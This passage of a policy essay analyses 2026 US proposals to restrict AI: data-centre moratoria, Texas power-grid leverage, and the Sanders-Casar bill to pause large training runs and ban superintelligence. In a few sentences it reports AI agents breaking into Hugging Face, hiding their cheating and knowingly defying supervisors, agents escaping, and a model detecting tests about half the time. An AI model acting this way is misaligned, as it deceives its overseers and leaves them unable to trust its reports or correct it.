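Moving abroad would be harder. Companies would need land, power and a friendly government, and under the Moratorium Act they would also need chips that the United States refused to export. Leahy and Alfour name the United Arab Emirates as a possible destination. The country has the money, but Iranian drones disabled two of Amazon's sites there in March. The export ban would answer much of the objection that companies would relocate, if the Commerce Department could enforce it. The record of chip smuggling into China suggests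 that some chips would still get through, though a buyer would find it difficult to fill a gigawatt campus with them.

President Trump and the technology companies argue that restrictions would let China win the AI race. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. If the American total stayed the same and China's doubled every year (an illustrative rate), China would catch up in a little under three years. To grow that fast, China would need far more chips than it can now make or smuggle, and a freeze on American building would not supply them. Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat too, because they build on American advances.

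So China would gain on the United States, but more slowly than the slogan implies. People worried mainly about Chinese military power would see any narrowing of the gap as harmful. Those who expect superintelligence to escape its builders' control would care less about losing the lead than about whether the delay ends in an agreement, and neither the bill nor the state measures include a plan for reaching one.

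### Electricity as a means of control

Regulators can keep a data centre from running by denying it electricity, even if it has a building permit and its hardware is installed. They can do this without knowing what its models will do. In Texas, ERCOT paused its approvals on the day Abbott asked for an audit, without needing a new law or having to examine any chips.

Texas also keeps some power over sites after they are connected. Under a 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, large users must pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and accept disconnection in an emergency. In November, state regulators proposed a standard contract that would add audits by ERCOT and the utility commission. The legislature wanted to protect the grid, but an AI regulator could use similar contracts to require information about a data centre's work and to cut its power if the operator refused. Koopmanschap and Barten's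 idea of switching off sites that inspectors cannot understand would need a legal power like this.

The Texas pause on data center interconnections may not apply to sites that generate all their own electricity, or to about 50 counties outside ERCOT's grid, according to the National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Private power plants are therefore the obvious way to avoid the pause. Kern finds that the projects being built in Texas tend to have their own power supply, such as a plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft with no grid connection.

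Gas turbines need air permits, so a state could block this route by refusing those too. Abbott tried this in September, but two campaign groups reported that within days the agency had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas plants meant for data centres. The agency said it then suspended the permits.

Public anger over electricity bills makes it harder for a regulator to have data centres shut down by cutting off their grid power. Many voters want data centres to bring their own electricity so that households don't pay for it, but the grid operator can't switch off a site that does so.

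## The bill to pause large models and ban superintelligence

On 23 September 2026 Senator Sanders introduced a second AI bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House), with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The construction bill Sanders introduced in March would stop companies from building data centres but let them train models of any size in the ones they have. The new bill would let companies keep building data centres, but they would have to stop developing large models until a new federal department had written rules for them, and they could never develop superintelligence.

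### The ban, the pause and the department

The ban on superintelligence is permanent and applies to everyone. The sponsors' press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or is capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government.

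The bill also bans some less capable systems that have what the sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. In the press release, Casar adds the ability to develop new AI in place of human researchers.

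The pause is temporary and covers AI systems trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more. It would last until a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was working and had set safety rules, with advice from a board of scientists. After that, a developer would go through a procedure much like reactor licensing:

1. It submits a plan to the department before development begins.
2. If the department authorises the work, it monitors the system throughout development.
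3. The department inspects the finished model and decides whether the developer may release it.
4. If the model later proves dangerous, the department can order the developer to disconnect it from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative.

The length of the pause would depend on how quickly the government could set up the department. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later but had no director until January 2012, because senators who objected to its powers blocked the nominee. A president who disliked the AI law could end the pause only by setting up a department he did not want, though he could fill it with officials who approved nearly everything.

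The department's duties would include supervising the destruction of any superintelligence. That makes sense if the system is still under control, or if it exists only as stored weights that nobody has run. If Yudkowsky is right about what a superintelligence would do, an order to destroy it would come too late.

### What a threshold of 10²⁵ catches

GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model known to have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training, and it used about twice that amount. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the threshold, and the number has certainly grown since. Grok 4 used about 50 times the threshold. The pause would therefore cover successors to all the leading chatbots and many second-rank models.

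Reaching the threshold is no longer very expensive. At 40% of its peak, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so a run of 10²⁵ takes

10²⁵ ÷ (1.4 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 7 million chip-hours

At an illustrative price of $2 an hour per rented chip, that would cost about $14 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. Universities and small firms would mostly stay below the threshold, but a medium-sized company could easily cross it.

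Other lawmakers have proposed different thresholds, or different consequences for crossing the same one. A 2025 bill by Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would require developers to submit their most powerful models to tests by the Department of Energy. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) reports a fine of at least $1 million a day for refusing.

| Rule | Training FLOP | What it requires above the threshold |
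|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ | No training at all |
| European Union's AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce serious risks |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | 10²⁵ | Stop, then get federal approval once the department is working |
| Hawley's bill | 10²⁶ | Submit to federal testing |

The bill would pause development, and Casar told reporters it would not stop all AI systems. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) concludes that the bill would not automatically prohibit existing chatbots and would mainly affect the next generation. A company could presumably keep selling access to a model it had already released, but could not train a larger one or substantially retrain the old one.

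The precursor ban makes this less certain. Today's models deceive people. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recalls that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. A strict reading of the ban on systems that can deceive humans would take most leading products off the market. The sponsors seem to intend something milder, because the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. But nobody knows how to remove deception reliably, and trying would involve further training, which the pause restricts. MIRI's treaty avoids this problem by allowing owners a fixed amount of extra training on old models. The easiest solution in the American bill would be an explicit exception for safety repairs.

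A fixed threshold also becomes less effective as training methods improve. If efficiency rises threefold a year, the rate MIRI assumes, a developer could match Grok 4 with less than 10²⁵ FLOP after about three and a half years. This would matter little in a short pause, but a long one would cover a shrinking share of the models it was meant to stop. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law as algorithms and hardware improve, and the American department would need a similar power. The permanent ban avoids this problem because it depends on what a system can do, regardless of how much computation went into it.

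### Pausing before anyone else does

The pause would begin without waiting for other countries. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, with the State Department's help, and to use export controls for the same purpose. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement.

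If the new department took a year to open, as the consumer bureau did, the pause would outlast the American lead over China, which Scher and colleagues estimate at around six months. China might take longer than that to catch up during a pause, because its developers build on American advances and have far fewer chips. American researchers could also keep testing new methods in runs below the threshold. This would help them recover once the pause ended, but it would not slow algorithmic progress.

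The bill provides no way to check what foreign data centres compute. That would require an international agreement, and by most estimates the equipment to check without exposing secrets is still years away. Checking compliance in the United States would be much easier. Few American companies train models above 10²⁵ FLOP, they employ thousands of people, and an executive who ordered a secret run would risk prison. So the bill could probably stop large training runs in the United States, but the government would not be sure whether anyone else had stopped.

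Letting construction continue creates another problem. If the largest site's power kept doubling every ten months, it would quadruple during a 20-month pause, and the first models trained afterwards might be a larger jump than any so far. The build-up would be a small version of the stockpile that Forethought fears under Plan A. Companies might build less if they could not train on the new chips, but they would still want them for serving customers. Sanders's construction bill would solve this problem if Congress passed both bills.

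The sponsors respond to the charge of acting alone by arguing that the danger does not depend on who builds the system. This argument is consistent for superintelligence, because a country that expects to lose control of a technology gives up nothing by renouncing it. It is weaker for the pause, which covers many models that are useful and, on present evidence, controllable enough for companies to sell. By the standard that Leahy and Alfour set out for ControlAI, the bill's ban is sound, but its pause is the unilateral disarmament they warn against.

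### What a court would have to decide

Many news reports, including Stan's (2026) *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, led with the penalty of up to 20 years in prison. The penalty would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to people acting outside a company, who recklessly violate the law. Ordinary engineers at a large developer would apparently not face prison. The company could lose its authorisation to operate, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and forfeit the assets and intellectual property involved.

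Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* described the penalties as on a par with those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. The comparison comes from the sponsors' own summary of the bill and is only partly right. Under federal law, 20 years is the maximum sentence for helping the nuclear programme of a terrorist group or of a state that sponsors terrorism, but anyone who builds or possesses a nuclear weapon without authority faces 25 years to life. The bill would therefore punish building a superintelligence less severely than the law punishes building a nuclear weapon, though its sponsors consider superintelligence a threat to all of humanity.

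A more important difference is what a prosecutor would have to prove. An expert witness can establish that a device is a nuclear weapon by examining it. Before a prosecutor could show that a model exceeds human performance "across most domains", the two sides would have to argue about which humans to compare it with, since a system may beat the average adult at chemistry and lose to a chemist. They would also have to agree on a list of domains and how to count them. The alternative test, whether a system could disempower humanity, is even harder to apply in court because nobody can safely run the experiment. Tests short of that are unreliable when the model detects that it is being tested, as GPT-6 Astra did about half the time.

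The sponsors have already narrowed their definition of superintelligence once. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September, would have covered any system that could "match or exceed" humans across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Some people would say that the best current models already meet that description. The press release of 23 September covered only systems that exceed humans across most domains. The change makes the ban easier to distinguish from a ban on existing products, but it also permits a system that equals the best human experts at everything and could do AI research around the clock.

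American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause about crimes that present "a serious potential risk of physical injury" for this reason. A defendant who had built a very capable model would probably make the same argument. The recklessness requirement would help the government somewhat, since prosecutors would have to show that the defendant knew of a serious risk and ignored it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that AI poses a risk of extinction, which prosecutors would surely use as evidence of that knowledge.

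Much of this difficulty would disappear if the department defined superintelligence itself. It could publish a list of tests and a score above which a system counted as superintelligent. A developer who released a model without submitting it to the tests would then commit a simple, provable offence. Most nuclear rules similarly penalise operators for acting without a licence or breaking its terms, so nobody has to prove that a reactor would have melted down. The pause already works this way, because a court can establish from a developer's records whether a run passed 10²⁵ FLOP.

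### Congress before and after the midterm elections

When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, the Associated Press reported that it was unlikely to pass a Congress where Republicans held the majority and lawmakers had struggled to agree on much weaker rules (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Both versions went to committee, and neither had advanced by November.

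Members of both parties were interested in AI oversight, but mostly in milder forms. Earlier in September, ten House members from both parties had asked their leaders to speed up pending oversight bills, citing the escapes of AI agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Possible Democratic candidates for president in 2028 were also releasing their own plans. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced his the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called for an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards", which is closer to the early stages of Belfield's agency than to a ban.

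Democrats then won control of Congress in the election of 3 November. Sanders raised the subject again in a Senate speech on 1 December, but the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and every unfinished bill lapses with it. He and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs under new numbers, as will Hawley.

The new Democratic majority helps the bill's supporters because it will decide which bills get hearings and votes, but it does not bring a ban much closer to becoming law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump can veto whatever passes until January 2029. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of both chambers. The election was also a poor measure of support for a ban, because the campaigns against data centres were mostly about electricity and water.

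A law with Republican votes would therefore probably look more like Hawley's testing programme than a moratorium. Axios sees a better chance of cross-party support in the campaign against data centres, where Sanders has allied with Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. If that alliance extended to superintelligence, some Republicans in Congress might follow, but Bannon has yet to show that he can influence their votes on AI.

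### Trump's position and the accord with six companies

President Trump opposes both the idea behind the bill and its details. At the United Nations, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced it, he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said that the United States was far ahead in the AI race and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar complained that the president wanted to encourage what experts were warning about.

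Trump and the bill's sponsors disagree over whether anyone could control a superintelligence. If the country that builds one first can control it, Trump's reasoning is sound and a pause would help China. If the system escapes its makers' control, as the sponsors fear, nobody wins, and a lead only determines which country has the accident. The two sides also add to the confusion by using the word "superintelligence" differently. Trump told the UN that he would say it instead of "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, while the bill uses it only for the systems it would ban.

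The Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements. In June Trump signed an executive order under which developers may share their models with the government before release. On 29 September, six days after the bill appeared, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to keep internal controls, hire outside auditors and make a board committee responsible for them. The Associated Press reported that Trump described this as self-policing. He also called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

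| | White House accord | Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Continue | Stop until the department is working |
| Who checks a model | Auditors hired by the company | A federal department |
| Superintelligence | Permitted | Banned permanently |
| Penalty for a breach | None in law | Prison, forfeiture, loss of authorisation |

The accord can take effect immediately and asks the companies for things they can do. If its auditors are competent, they may catch lax security or concealed incidents, which would have been useful in the summer of 2026. But an auditor who found that a company was close to losing control of a model could only tell the company, and perhaps the public. The government has stronger powers. In June it used export control law to force Anthropic to cut off access to two models, so the administration objects more to standing rules than to intervention.

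### Companies, their employees and safety groups

The company leaders' positions fall between Trump's and the bill's. Amodei, Altman and Musk had all asked for more government oversight than the president wanted. Leaving aside the pause, Amodei's proposed agency and mandatory audits have much in common with the department that Sanders and Casar propose. But his case for slowing down depends on companies and countries doing it together, and the bill would bind only American companies.

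Casar replied that no other industry gets to regulate itself according to its own appetite for risk. In an earlier statement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Casar said that advanced AI was less regulated than "the average food truck". The comparison leaves out some state laws and export controls, but no federal law requires a developer to get approval before training or releasing a model, while a reactor builder needs approval before pouring the foundations.

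Several employees of the companies endorsed the bill in their own names. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could go very well or very badly and that nobody should gamble on it, according to the Los Angeles Times. Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, who was not speaking for the company, thinks the present course will most likely end in existential catastrophe. Their support is notable because the bill could end much of their employers' business, though a handful of signatures is weak evidence of what most of their colleagues think. In the July letter, many more employees asked only for the means to slow down.

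Not all AI safety campaign groups supported the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called on Trump and Xi to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal. People who share the sponsors' fear may still think that a bill with no chance of passing takes attention that would be better given to an agreement with China or a modest testing law. The opposite view is that a ban has to be proposed for years before it becomes thinkable, and that proposing one makes a testing law look moderate in the meantime. There is little evidence for either view.

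### The 2025 statement and public opinion

The demand for a ban had reached a wide audience a year before. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 letter that Yudkowsky declined to sign, published a short statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would stay until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser.

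Such different people could easily sign the statement because it left out the questions a law must settle, such as who would enforce the ban and how anyone would recognise a superintelligence. The statement also set conditions for lifting the ban, whereas the bill makes it permanent. That difference is smaller in practice, since a later Congress could repeal the bill's ban if researchers solved the problem.

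The institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults alongside the statement. Some 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. The institute had an interest in the answer, and people who have not considered the drawbacks of requiring proof are likely to agree with a question about "proven" safety. YouGov found in mid-2025 that 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. That is a large minority for such an extreme outcome, but people can be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely. Both polls came before the escapes of 2026, which may have raised the numbers.

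### Britain and the European Union

Legislators in Britain and the European Union appear to have produced nothing as strict. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a ControlAI campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, arguing that superintelligence would endanger national and global security. A private member's bill introduced in 2025 by Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, would create an AI authority but would not ban AI systems at any level of capability. Such bills seldom become law without the government's help.

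The European Union's AI Act is the strongest law in force, and it uses the same threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of models above that threshold must assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft, but they do not need permission to train them. The Act bans some uses of AI, including social scoring by governments and companies, but it does not ban superintelligence.
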